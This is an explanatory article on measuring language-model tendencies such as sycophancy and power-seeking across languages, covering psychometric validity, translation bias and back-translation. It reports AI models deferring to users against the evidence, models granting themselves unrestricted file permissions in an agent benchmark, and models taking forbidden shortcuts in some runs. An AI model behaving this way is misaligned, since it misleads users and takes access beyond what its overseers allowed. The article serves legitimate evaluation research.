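# Do Tests of Language Model Tendencies Measure the Same Thing in Every Language?

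## What these tests measure and what can differ between languages

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions, hold conversations and operate other software. Most tests of these models measure capability, such as whether a model can solve an equation, translate a contract or find a flaw in code. A dispositional evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, a model may give the right answer when asked for the capital of Australia, but still agree with a user who is sure that it is Sydney. This is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or deferring to a user against the evidence, or against the model's own better answer. Safety researchers also test for power-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping influence, resources or freedom from oversight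 beyond what a task needs.

Researchers write most of these tests in English. To learn how a model behaves in Hindi or Japanese, they usually translate the English test and compare the model's scores on the two versions. When the scores differ, the model may behave differently in the two languages, or the translated test may measure something that the original did not. Psychologists who compare people across cultures have worked on this problem for decades, and language model researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

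### Tendencies and abilities

The technical literature often calls this kind of tendency a propensity. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the fragility of a wine glass, which is fragile even while it stands whole on the shelf because it would break if somebody struck it hard enough. Abilities and tendencies are both dispositions in this sense, since they concern what a system would do under certain conditions, but the conditions that matter are different. A tester measures an ability by varying the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and a tendency by varying the incentives, such as whether a refusal would seem to disappoint the user or whether anyone appears to be watching.

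A single percentage over a fixed set of questions is therefore a rather poor description of a tendency, because it depends on the mix of situations in the test. A translator can change that mix without meaning to. If the users in the Hindi version sound more insistent, the score may rise even if the model reacts to insistence the same way in both languages.

Tendencies also differ from abilities in that more is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The three options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a chooser who is too cautious or too reckless misses the best one. Deference is similar, because a model that never deferred to users would reject their corrections even when they were right.

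### Four test formats

The oldest format is the self-report questionnaire, in which the model rates how much it agrees with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion", a standard indicator of assertiveness in people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings from a range of models with the advice the same models gave in realistic situations. The ratings predicted the advice poorly. For example, models endorsed thinking before acting but often recommended acting impulsively.

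In a forced-choice test, the tester fixes the possible answers beforehand. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) paired each prompt with one reply that validates the user's view and another that disagrees or refuses. They calculated how probable each reply was under the model, averaging over its tokens (words or pieces of words) so that length alone did not decide the result. They counted the item as sycophantic if the validating reply scored higher. Because the model writes nothing, this method avoids the garbled text that models can produce in languages that were rare in their training data, but it also doesn't show what the model would have answered without fixed options.

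Other tests use free conversation and a judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. For example, in Petri, an open-source toolbox that Anthropic launched in October 2025, an "auditor" model simulates a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge then scores the transcript for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy.

An agent scenario gives the model tools and a job. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) puts models in charge of a Linux computer, where one task is to create an account named "auditor" that can only read log files. A model that creates the account and also edits the permissions file to give itself unrestricted access has taken power that the job did not require. Judges read the command log for signs of such behavior. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) relies mainly on a program that checks the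 final state of the computer. Each of its seven office-like tasks has an official route and a shortcut, which the rules forbid in most versions. The program records separately whether the model finished the task and whether it used the shortcut. Together, ten models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, so in this case the tendency varied with the incentive.

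### Items, constructs and invariance

Each question, statement or scenario in a test is an item. The construct is the tendency that the designers want the items to measure. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the answers. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a language model's responses, without implying an inner psychological state.

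Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores reflect what the test is meant to measure. An English sycophancy test made up entirely of obscure medical claims would have low construct validity even before translation, because a model could agree with the false claims for lack of medical knowledge.

Comparing scores between languages also requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the construct have the same expected answers whatever the language. If a model is exactly as deferential in Hindi as in English, an invariant test will yield the same score in both, apart from chance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a failure of invariance would mean either that the test is flawed or that the construct is a different thing in the two groups.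 Invariance comes in degrees, and comparing average scores requires one of the stronger ones.

### Three kinds of bias

*Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) defines bias as a difference in scores that does not correspond to a difference in the underlying trait. For example, a question about the capital of Poland in an international geography test favors pupils in central Europe over pupils in Australia, which biases the scores if the examiners want to compare general knowledge of geography. The paper applies the term to comparisons rather than to tests themselves, so the same questionnaire may be biased between Germans and Japanese but work well between Germans and Danes. Similarly, we can't assume that a sycophancy test that works well for comparing English and Dutch will also work for comparing English and Hindi.

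Their scheme has three kinds of bias. Construct bias occurs when the thing being measured is not the same in both groups. Being a good son or daughter involves more obligations in Chinese societies than in Western ones, including financial care for ageing parents, so a Western questionnaire on the subject leaves part of it out. A sycophancy test could have the same problem if it showed the model a user's weak business plan and counted every reply without an outright objection as flattery. If speakers of one language understand "this will need a good deal of thought" as a clear no, the reply is honest in that language but evasive in English. The test would then measure flattery in English and, in the other language, something that is partly ordinary courtesy.

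Method bias comes from how researchers run a study: who the respondents are, what form the questions and answers take, and how the session goes. Van de Vijver and Tanzer report that Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than White Americans did, and that the difference disappeared on a ten-point scale. Respondents may also show acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which matters for any test that counts agreements. In a sycophancy test, a form of address could have the same effect. Hindi has several words for "you", so a translator has to choose a level of respect that the English doesn't specify. If the translator always chooses the most respectful one, every simulated user becomes more formal, and the model may agree more on every item.

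A uniform shift like this is hard to detect. Comparing the items with one another does not help much, because all of them have moved by the same amount. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) warns that researchers can misread such a shift as a real cultural difference.

Item bias, also known as differential item functioning, can affect a single item while the rest of the test is sound. An item is biased when respondents from different groups who are equal on the construct are not equally likely to endorse it. He and van de Vijver give the example of "I never make a long trip without checking the safety of my car", a statement that comes from a social desirability scale and does not apply to most college students in developing countries. In a sycophancy test, an English item might end with a neutral "Is that correct?" while the Hindi version ends with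 *hai na?*, which is closer to "isn't it?" and invites a yes.

### An invented case: 30% in English, 45% in Hindi

In a hypothetical test, a user states 200 false claims to a model with some conviction, in both English and Hindi. The model agrees with 60 of them (30%) in English and 90 (45%) in Hindi. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this 15-point difference, because the margin of error with 200 items per language is only about 9 points. Adding items would shrink that margin but would not remove systematic bias, which recurs every time someone repeats the study. The difference has four other possible explanations.

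The model may really be more deferential in Hindi. Suppose that in both languages it can recognise 80% of the claims as false when no user is pressing it, and that it agrees with 70% of the claims it cannot judge. If in English it also agrees with 20% of the claims it can recognise as false, its overall rate of agreement is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%. If in Hindi it agrees with about 39% of those claims, the overall rate is 45%.

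The model may instead know less in Hindi. If both rates of giving way stay as they were in English, but the model recognises only half of the claims as false, the total is again 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%, with no change in deference. This resembles comparing two samples with unequal schooling in cross-cultural psychology. The total score cannot separate the two explanations, but a tester can begin to do so by first asking each question without any pressure, as Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) do in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*.

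The translation may have made agreement more polite or more natural, perhaps in only some of the items. Suppose 150 items still draw agreement 30% of the time, while the other 50, which all end in the leading tag *hai na?* ("isn't it?"), draw it 90% of the time. The model then agrees 45 + 45 = 90 times. The score is accurate in the sense that the model did agree that often. But an English test with the same leading endings might have produced the same number, in which case the wording would explain the whole difference.

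Finally, the scoring may err more often in Hindi. Suppose the model agreed with 60 claims and rejected 140 in each language. If the judge mistakes 30 of the Hindi rejections for agreement, perhaps because they open with a polite remark about the user's point, it will count 90 agreements in Hindi.

Several of these causes can operate together, and they can cancel each other out, so equal scores need checking as much as unequal ones. For example, a judge that missed a third of the agreements in Hindi would report a true rate of 45% as 30%. If the rate in the other language were 30%, the model would appear to behave identically in both.

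The invented numbers are fairly close to real ones. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) gave four models a forced-choice sycophancy test and found rates 12 to 16 points higher in a culturally adapted Hindi version than in English. One model also took a literal Hindi translation. The change of language accounted for about 2 points of its gap, and the change of content for about 14. With 50 prompts per version, the estimate is imprecise (the interval for the 14 points runs from 4 to 26), but it suggests that much of an apparent effect of Hindi can come from the content of the Hindi items.

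### Why the cause matters

Developers offer their models in many languages, but most of their evidence about how safely those models behave comes from English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises a survey by Yong and colleagues of nearly 300 safety publications, which found that even widely used languages other than English receive minimal attention.

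Differences between languages can be very large. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on translated versions of the same prompts in 12 Indic languages, and the safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. That is alarming if it reflects how the models behave, but some of the disagreement may come from the translations or the scoring.

How a developer should respond to the 30% and 45% results depends on what caused the difference. If the model is more deferential in Hindi, it makes sense to train it on Hindi conversations in which the assistant politely maintains its answer. If its knowledge is weaker in Hindi, it needs better knowledge, and the same training could instead teach it to contradict users whether or not they are right. If the judge misread 30 courteous rejections, the developer would be retraining a model that already behaved the same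 way in both languages.

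## Checking that the original test measures a tendency at all

A good translation preserves whatever the English test measures. If the English scores do not reflect the tendency the test is meant to measure, the translated scores will have the same flaw, and later checks of equivalence between the languages may not reveal it. Suppose a questionnaire about deference actually measures how readily a model picks the word "agree", and the Hindi version measures the same habit. The two versions are equivalent in the technical sense, but we cannot learn anything about deference by comparing their scores.

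A tester therefore has to check the English test on its own first. Psychologists have several ways to do this, some much more informative than others.

Internal consistency is how far respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which equals 1 when the items rise and fall together perfectly. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to validate human personality tests on models, treats values from 0.7 as acceptable and from 0.9 as excellent, but adds that a high alpha is not enough to establish reliability. A high alpha shows that the items have something in common, but that may not be what the test is meant to measure.

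Factor analysis groups items whose answers correlate. If a questionnaire covers five traits, its items should form five groups, and a different grouping suggests that something other than those traits is shaping the answers. Testers can use oppositely worded items to check whether respondents react to the content, since anyone who agrees with "I worry about things" should tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". They can also check whether scores correlate with scores on related tests as theory predicts, and whether they predict behavior outside the test. Predicting behavior matters most for a safety test, because developers want to know how a model will treat its users.

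### How a habit of agreeing can pass for a trait

In an invented example, four models rate four statements, such as "I usually go along with what the user believes", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with any statement counts as deference. But the models' answers do not depend on the statements' content. Model A tends to agree with anything, model D tends to disagree with anything, and the other two fall in between.

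| Model | Answers to items 1–4 | Total when all four items favor deference | Total when items 3 and 4 have the opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 19 | 13 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 15 | 13 |
| C | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 11 | 11 |
| D | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 7 | 13 |

With the original wording, alpha is 0.96 and model A appears far more deferential than model D. The tester then replaces items 3 and 4 with opposites, such as "I tell users when they are wrong", and scores them in reverse, so that a 5 counts as a 1. The items' content doesn't affect these models' answers, so the answers stay the same. The models' totals become nearly equal and alpha falls below zero.

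The same habit could produce a false difference between languages. If one model answered like A in English and like B in Hindi, its deference score would be 4 points lower in Hindi on the original questionnaire but the same in both languages on the balanced one.

### Agreement with a statement and its opposite

An early paper on this problem, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item personality test online. It calculated an "agree bias" on the five-point scale by reversing the scores of the opposite-worded items and subtracting their average from the average of the other items. A program that strongly agreed with everything would have a bias of 4. The average for people was close to zero, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had a bias of 1.5. GPT-4 had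 a bias of 0.6, which was higher than that of 89% of the people.

Those models are long out of date, but a much larger study, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), found a related problem in newer ones. It gave 56 models a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). About half of the items for each trait are reverse-worded, so researchers can distinguish the trait from a habit of giving the same answer whatever the item says.

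In their framework, a model's average answer to the forward-worded items reflects its trait plus its habit, and its average answer to the reverse-worded items reflects the mirror image of the trait plus the same habit. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference between these averages is 0.2, so the model is only slightly above the midpoint on the trait. Half their sum is 4.0, one point above the midpoint, so the model has a strong habit of agreeing.

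Across many respondents, the two averages should be negatively correlated if traits cause most of the differences, and positively correlated if habits do. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Under the same framework, a correlation of *r* means that habit accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation between respondents, which is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

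*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes these correlations in a summary of results from 29 instruments, but the correlations come from the Big Five inventory alone. Across the full set, which adds 24 measures of risk preference, the models' answers appeared less consistent on instruments with a larger share of reverse-worded items (a correlation of −0.95). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 where nearly all items pointed the same way, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced instruments, much as in the invented example.

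Some of the 56 models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the habit is not always one of agreeing, and Meyer and colleagues doubt that it is simply a by-product of training models to please users. More capable models had less of it. On Meyer and colleagues' index of bias, open-weight models averaged 0.48 and the ten proprietary ones 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models were those available in spring 2026. Later ones may be less biased, but testers would need to include reverse-worded items to check.

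### When the traits collapse into one

Opposite-worded items will detect a model that ignores content, but not one that always describes itself favorably. Such a model disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. In the framework of Meyer and colleagues, this pattern counts as trait. Factor structure can provide a clue, because a tendency to give the flattering answer should push scores on several supposedly separate traits in the same direction.

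Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found a pattern of this kind. They first assessed content validity, or whether the items are relevant to what they are supposed to measure. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a language model. None of the original human items had sufficient content validity, although items adapted for models could. The researchers then gave the best of five candidate inventories to 244 models from 49 families.

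Scores on four of the five traits were almost interchangeable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Comparisons of models before and after they were trained as assistants suggested that this training had shifted the scores toward socially desirable traits. The four traits might therefore correlate because the models describe themselves as good assistants in general, though the correlations alone don't prove this. Since the inventory barely distinguished 244 models from one another, it seems unlikely to detect differences between one model's answers in two languages.

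The 2023 study by Sühr, Samadi and colleagues had also failed to recover the five traits, even after assigning the models a range of personas to create variation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had more success with items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He found five factors in the answers of 25 models, each with an alpha of at least 0.93, and the same factors reappeared when he split the data in half. Stricter confirmatory tests gave a poor fit, so the main evidence for the factors is this replication. Still, by the usual internal standards, his questionnaire was far better for models than the human ones.

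### Do the scores predict behavior?

A test can have a sensible structure and still fail to predict anything. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined this by giving 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They first checked whether answers stayed the same after small changes to the questionnaires. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed those of 150 people in the United States. But reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, had a large effect. Only 19% of the answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, stayed the same on the sexism questionnaire.

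The scores did correlate as theory predicts. Models that scored higher on racism tended to score higher on sexism (0.47), and those that put more weight on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism (0.43), which portrays women as pure but in need of men's protection. This is fairly weak evidence. With only 17 models, the true value behind a correlation of 0.47 could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.8. A model may also have learned from its training text that these attitudes go together. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers had already been exposed to widely used inventories, including the morality questionnaire.

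Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with behavior. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas. The questionnaire scores had weak or negative correlations with behavior in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. The questionnaire's direct statements about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. Each questionnaire had only one matching task, so another task might have shown a closer link, but the negative correlations suggest that the scores are a poor warning of how a model will behave.

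These results don't show whether the problem is using questionnaires written for humans or asking models about themselves. Contreras's study helps separate these explanations because its items are about typical model behavior. Each of the 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times. The models also responded to 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, which produced 2,500 samples. Then 151 people rated 300 of these samples on the same five characteristics that the questionnaire covers.

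On average, the models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings did contain information, since they correlated 0.51 with ratings from language model judges. People rated caution more reliably than any other characteristic, yet their ratings correlated −0.14 with self-reported caution. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero. Self-reported verbosity also did not predict how many words a model wrote.

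For deference, the characteristic closest to sycophancy, the correlation was −0.10, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.23. The deference ratings were among the least reliable, so this figure alone doesn't rule out a modest link. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with the poor match between ratings and advice that Taubenfeld and colleagues found. STONIC, a study that Didenko and colleagues summarize, found the same pattern for values, with a median correlation of 0.04 between a model's ranking of values on a questionnaire and its ranking in free-text responses.

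More specific questions can predict behavior better under some conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward particular tasks, such as a risky card game, then had them do the tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated 0.47 with behavior in a sycophancy task based on group pressure, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing.

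When the questionnaire and the task were given in separate conversations, however, the correlation for sycophancy collapsed. The models' behavior in the task was not consistent from one conversation to the next, so the questionnaire had no stable tendency to predict. The earlier correlation probably arose because the model's questionnaire answers were still in its context when it did the task. This is a serious limitation because safety testers usually want to predict behavior in new conversations, where the user has not given the model a questionnaire.

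### Dropping, repairing or replacing human questionnaires

Researchers disagree about what should follow from these failures. Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers should stop using human tests to draw conclusions about human-like traits in AI. They compare this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate the items of a personality test using answers from a particular human population, so the items may not reflect the same traits in a language model.

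They also argue that many apparent successes came from tests the models were unlikely to fail. People's average scores on Big Five traits are often close to the middle of the scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced test will also score near the middle, so a finding that its personality is "human-like" may mean very little. The models in the invented example would pass such a comparison, because their average scores on the balanced version are about 3 out of 5.

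Others think that human tests can work if researchers validate them first. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* is the best-known example. According to Jung and colleagues, it found high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models. But the study created its sample of respondents by adding descriptions of random personas to the prompts, and Jung and colleagues warn that the results could depend on which personas the researchers chose. They favor adapting the tests by keeping the psychological theory but replacing abstract statements with realistic tasks. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier fix, reversing the answer scale on half of the items, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

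The main disagreement is over whether the trouble comes from human concepts or from self-description. If human concepts were the whole problem, items about model behavior should have fixed it, but in the study by Contreras they did not. The case against using self-reports to measure behavior is therefore stronger than the case against human concepts. Sycophancy is a human concept, and testers can study it by looking at what models do.

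Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They started from earlier research and dictionary definitions of sycophancy. In three studies, 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot. The final scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots that the researchers told to flatter the user scored higher on all three than chatbots told to challenge the user. The scale therefore responds to large differences in sycophancy, but differences between ordinary models, or between languages, may be much smaller. Scores also rose with perceived empathy, so a tester would need to make sure that a warmer writing style doesn't count as flattery.

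A more modest alternative is to use benchmarks only to rank models, without claiming to measure a trait. Sühr and colleagues accept this use, citing work on image recognition in which the ranking of models stayed the same on newly collected test images even though their accuracy changed. But rankings offer little help in determining whether one model is more deferential in Hindi than in English, because that depends on the level of the scores.

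### Checking a test of behavior

Behavioral tests need these checks as much as questionnaires do. Meyer and colleagues' risk measures included tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where the models often favored one label or position regardless of the payoffs. The forced-choice scenarios in *GYROval* have a related weakness. Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify which answer counts toward the score in 141 items. It was the second option in 129 of them, and the main study kept the order fixed. A model that slightly preferred second options would therefore appear to hold particular values. A forced-choice sycophancy test needs to present each pair of replies in both orders.

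Tests of the same tendency may also measure different things. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark called SycEval, describes how SycEval varies the timing and strength of a user's objections, while another benchmark, ELEPHANT, tests for excessive protection of the user's self-image. A model could be stubborn about facts and still praise a bad business plan. A tester should check whether the two scores correlate across models before treating either as a measure of sycophancy in general. The audit also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

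A habit of agreeing with any statement is harder to separate from sycophancy than from the traits in a personality test, because agreeing with the user is part of sycophancy. One solution is to present each claim in three versions: with a user who believes it, with a user who believes the opposite, and with no user opinion. Suppose a model accepts a false claim 60% of the time when the user believes it. If it accepts the claim just as often in the other two versions, it is probably mistaken about the facts or inclined to say yes to any statement. If the rate falls to 20% with no user opinion and to 5% when the user believes the opposite, the model is responding to the user's opinion.

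A tester can also change the tendency directly, which is rarely possible with people. For the English half of the invented 200-claim test, the tester would run the same model with an instruction to defer to users, then again with an instruction to correct them. The score should rise under the instruction to defer and fall under the instruction to correct, while the model's answers to the same questions without a user's opinion should stay about the same. If the score barely moves even though the conversations plainly differ, the items or the scoring need to be revised before translation begins.

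## Translating and adapting the test items

Once the English test works, researchers have to put it into Hindi or Japanese without changing what it measures. Translation in the narrow sense replaces the words of an item, while adaptation also changes its content where the new language or culture requires it. For example, a question about tipping a waiter may need a different situation in a country where people don't usually tip.

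The best-known professional standard is the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), which has 18 guidelines in six groups. Three of them cover what developers need before they start: permission from the test's owner, evidence that the construct being measured overlaps enough between the two populations, and a plan for limiting cultural and linguistic differences irrelevant to that construct.

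Five more cover work on the items. Developers should choose translators who know the culture and the subject of the test as well as both languages, and use a suitable translation procedure. They should show that the instructions and items mean much the same in both versions, check that the answer format suits the new test takers, and run a pilot. Four guidelines cover confirming statistically that the versions are equivalent and that the new one is reliable and valid. The last six cover administration, interpretation and documentation. One of these limits score comparisons to the level of invariance that developers have established.

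The guidelines assume that a new group of people will take the translated version. In a dispositional evaluation, the same model usually takes both versions, so it is less clear who the "population" is. But the translator still needs to know how Hindi speakers talk, and preferably how they talk to a chatbot, because the simulated users in the test have to sound like them.

### Back-translation

The most familiar procedure is back-translation, in which someone who has not seen the original translates the translated item back into the source language. Psychologists had used it before, but Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, made it a standard method. His full procedure has more steps than many later users remember:

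1. Write English that is easy to translate, with short sentences, repeated nouns instead of pronouns, and no metaphors.
2. Find translators who know the subject.
3. Have one translate the text and another translate it back without seeing the original.
4. Have raters look for differences in meaning. If they find any, revise the text and repeat the previous step.
5. Try the translation on speakers of the language, revise it, and ask a bilingual person to criticize it.
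6. Give the English version to some bilingual people, the translation to others and a mixture to the rest, and compare their answers.
7. Report how well each check worked.

The revisions in step 4 can change the English too. If an expression has no good counterpart in the other language, the researcher replaces it in both versions, so that neither has priority. Psychologists call this decentering.

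Brislin developed the procedure at the University of Guam, where 94 bilingual students translated or back-translated essays in ten languages. He then applied it to the 33-item social desirability questionnaire that includes the statement about checking the safety of one's car. Translating it into Chamorro, a language of Guam, took three rounds, six translators and more than 200 hours. After two rounds of back-translation, a trial with ten Chamorro speakers led to further changes. Eighty bilingual students in four groups then answered the questionnaire in English, Chamorro or a mixture. The groups' average scores were between 13.95 and 14.45.

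That last check doesn't transfer easily to language models. It works with people because randomly formed groups of bilinguals should have about the same average level of the trait, so a difference in scores suggests that the translation caused it. A model can also answer in both languages, but the tester can't assume it has the same tendency in both, because that is what they are trying to find out. The earlier checks on the wording therefore matter more for models than they did for Brislin's students.

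### Why a bad translation can pass

Brislin knew that a back-translation could match the original even when the translation between them was poor. The two translators may share a habit of pairing words that are not really equivalent, such as *amigo* and "friend". A capable back-translator may work out what a clumsy sentence was supposed to mean. Or the first translator may have kept the English grammar, which makes the text easy to turn back into English but hard for anyone else to read.

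cApStAn's *why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* notes that literal translations tend to score well in back-translation but often lead to item bias (differential item functioning). Polite and familiar forms of address are also likely to come back as the same English "you". When a translator has deliberately changed an item to make it work, the back-translation shows a discrepancy that looks like a mistake. cApStAn is a translation company that sells its own methods, but anyone who knows a language with two words for "you" can check the point about forms of address.

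Brislin's results also suggest that back-translation is an imperfect guide to translation quality. The number of errors that raters found by comparing the original English with the back-translation correlated 0.58 with the number that bilingual raters found in the translations themselves. In one case, a very good translation into Palauan had a very poor back-translation, so the second translator had introduced the errors.

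In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr examined back-translation using records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Additional people compared the same back-translations with the original questionnaire, but they didn't consistently detect the same flaws. Behr then had native speakers check the actual translations. Back-translation had uncovered some problems, but it had also produced quite a number of false alarms and left many problems hidden.

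Defenders of back-translation usually present it as one step among several. In medical research, for example, a patient questionnaire typically goes through translation, reconciliation of different drafts, back-translation, review and a pilot. Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) report in *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* that the main organizations in that field generally agree that reviewing the back-translation is an important part of this process. Back-translation also gives a researcher who can't read the target language a way to discuss the translation with people who can.

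Experimental evidence supports a limited use of back-translation. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, ranked three Vietnamese translations of part of a helicopter manual by the number of errors in their back-translations. The order was the same when a Vietnamese linguist read the translations directly and when Vietnamese airmen took a comprehension test, scoring on average 6.1 out of 10 with the best translation, 4.3 with the middle one and 2.6 with the worst. Back-translation can therefore distinguish good translations from bad ones, at least when the differences are large and the text consists of technical facts. But a translated sycophancy item can have all its facts right and still fail because the user sounds too respectful. Sinaiko and Brislin advised researchers always to combine back-translation with other checks.

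### Translating as a team

Many survey researchers now prefer a team method called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Janet Harkness, a specialist in cross-national surveys, developed it, and the European Social Survey uses it. Two or more translators work independently, then meet with a reviewer to go through their drafts item by item and agree on a version, which may combine the drafts or be new. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. The team then tests the translation on members of the public. Throughout the process, it records its decisions and the reasons for them.

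The main difference from back-translation is that the team discusses the Hindi text itself. If one translator writes *aap* for "you" and another writes the less formal *tum*, the team sees the disagreement immediately. Back-translation into English would hide it, since both words become "you".

Direct evidence that teams do better is scarce. When Behr and Hanke (2019) presented their plans for an experiment on back-translation and TRAPD, they pointed to a lack of empirical data on how translation processes perform. An older result from Sinaiko and Brislin suggests that teams may do better. Three-man crews of Vietnamese airmen followed a written procedure to adjust part of a helicopter's engine. Two translators produced one version of the procedure by working independently, reviewing each other's drafts and writing a joint version, which a linguist then revised. Crews using it completed 73.1%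 of the steps without error, about the same as American crews using the English manual. Crews using a single freelance translator's version completed 40.3% without error, and those using a commercial translation company's version completed 11.0%.

The commercial translator also lacked the glossaries of technical terms that the others had, so teamwork was not the only difference. Two bilingual readers, one of them an expert in helicopter maintenance, thought a commercial translation was "pretty good", but most of the airmen whom the researchers asked about the best translation disliked it, mainly because of unfamiliar Vietnamese technical terms. An expert's impression that a translation reads well is therefore not enough, and pretesting needs to find out what readers do with the text.

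For a sycophancy test, the tester could show each translated item to Hindi speakers and ask what the user believes, how sure the user sounds and how polite the request is. English speakers would answer the same questions about the original. If the user seems much more certain in the Hindi version, the tester needs to revise it before testing any model with it.

### Two items in Hindi

The items below are invented examples. In the sycophancy item, a user makes a false claim in a chat. The power-seeking item comes from a scenario in which a model handling mail for an American homeowners' association discovers that it could give itself the right to approve spending. The sentence in the table describes to the model what this would mean.

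| Version | Sycophancy item | Power-seeking item |
|---|---|---|
| English | I'm pretty sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. What do you think? | This would increase your influence in the homeowners' association. |
| Literal Hindi | *Mujhe poora yakeen hai ki Australia ki rajdhani Sydney hai. Aapka kya vichar hai?* | *Isse makan-malik sangh mein aapka rasukh badhega.* |
| Back-translation | I'm completely sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney. What do you think? | This will increase your influence in the homeowners' association. |
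| Adapted Hindi | *Mujhe kaafi yakeen hai ki Australia ki rajdhani Sydney hai. Tumhe kya lagta hai?* | *Iske baad aap RWA ke kharch khud manzoor kar sakenge.* |

The back-translation of the sycophancy item shows one mistake. The translator stayed close to the English sentence but turned "pretty sure" into "completely sure", and a user who sounds more certain might get more agreement. Replacing *poora* (full) with *kaafi* (fairly) corrects this.

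The back-translation does not reveal the change in politeness. *Aapka kya vichar hai?* is a respectful and rather formal request for an opinion, whereas the English user is chatting. The casual *Tumhe kya lagta hai?* would also be translated back as "What do you think?" The adapted version uses the casual form, but that form isn't clearly correct, since Hindi speakers often say *aap* to strangers and may do so with a chatbot. The tester could look at how real users write, or run the item with both forms to see whether the form of address affects the score.

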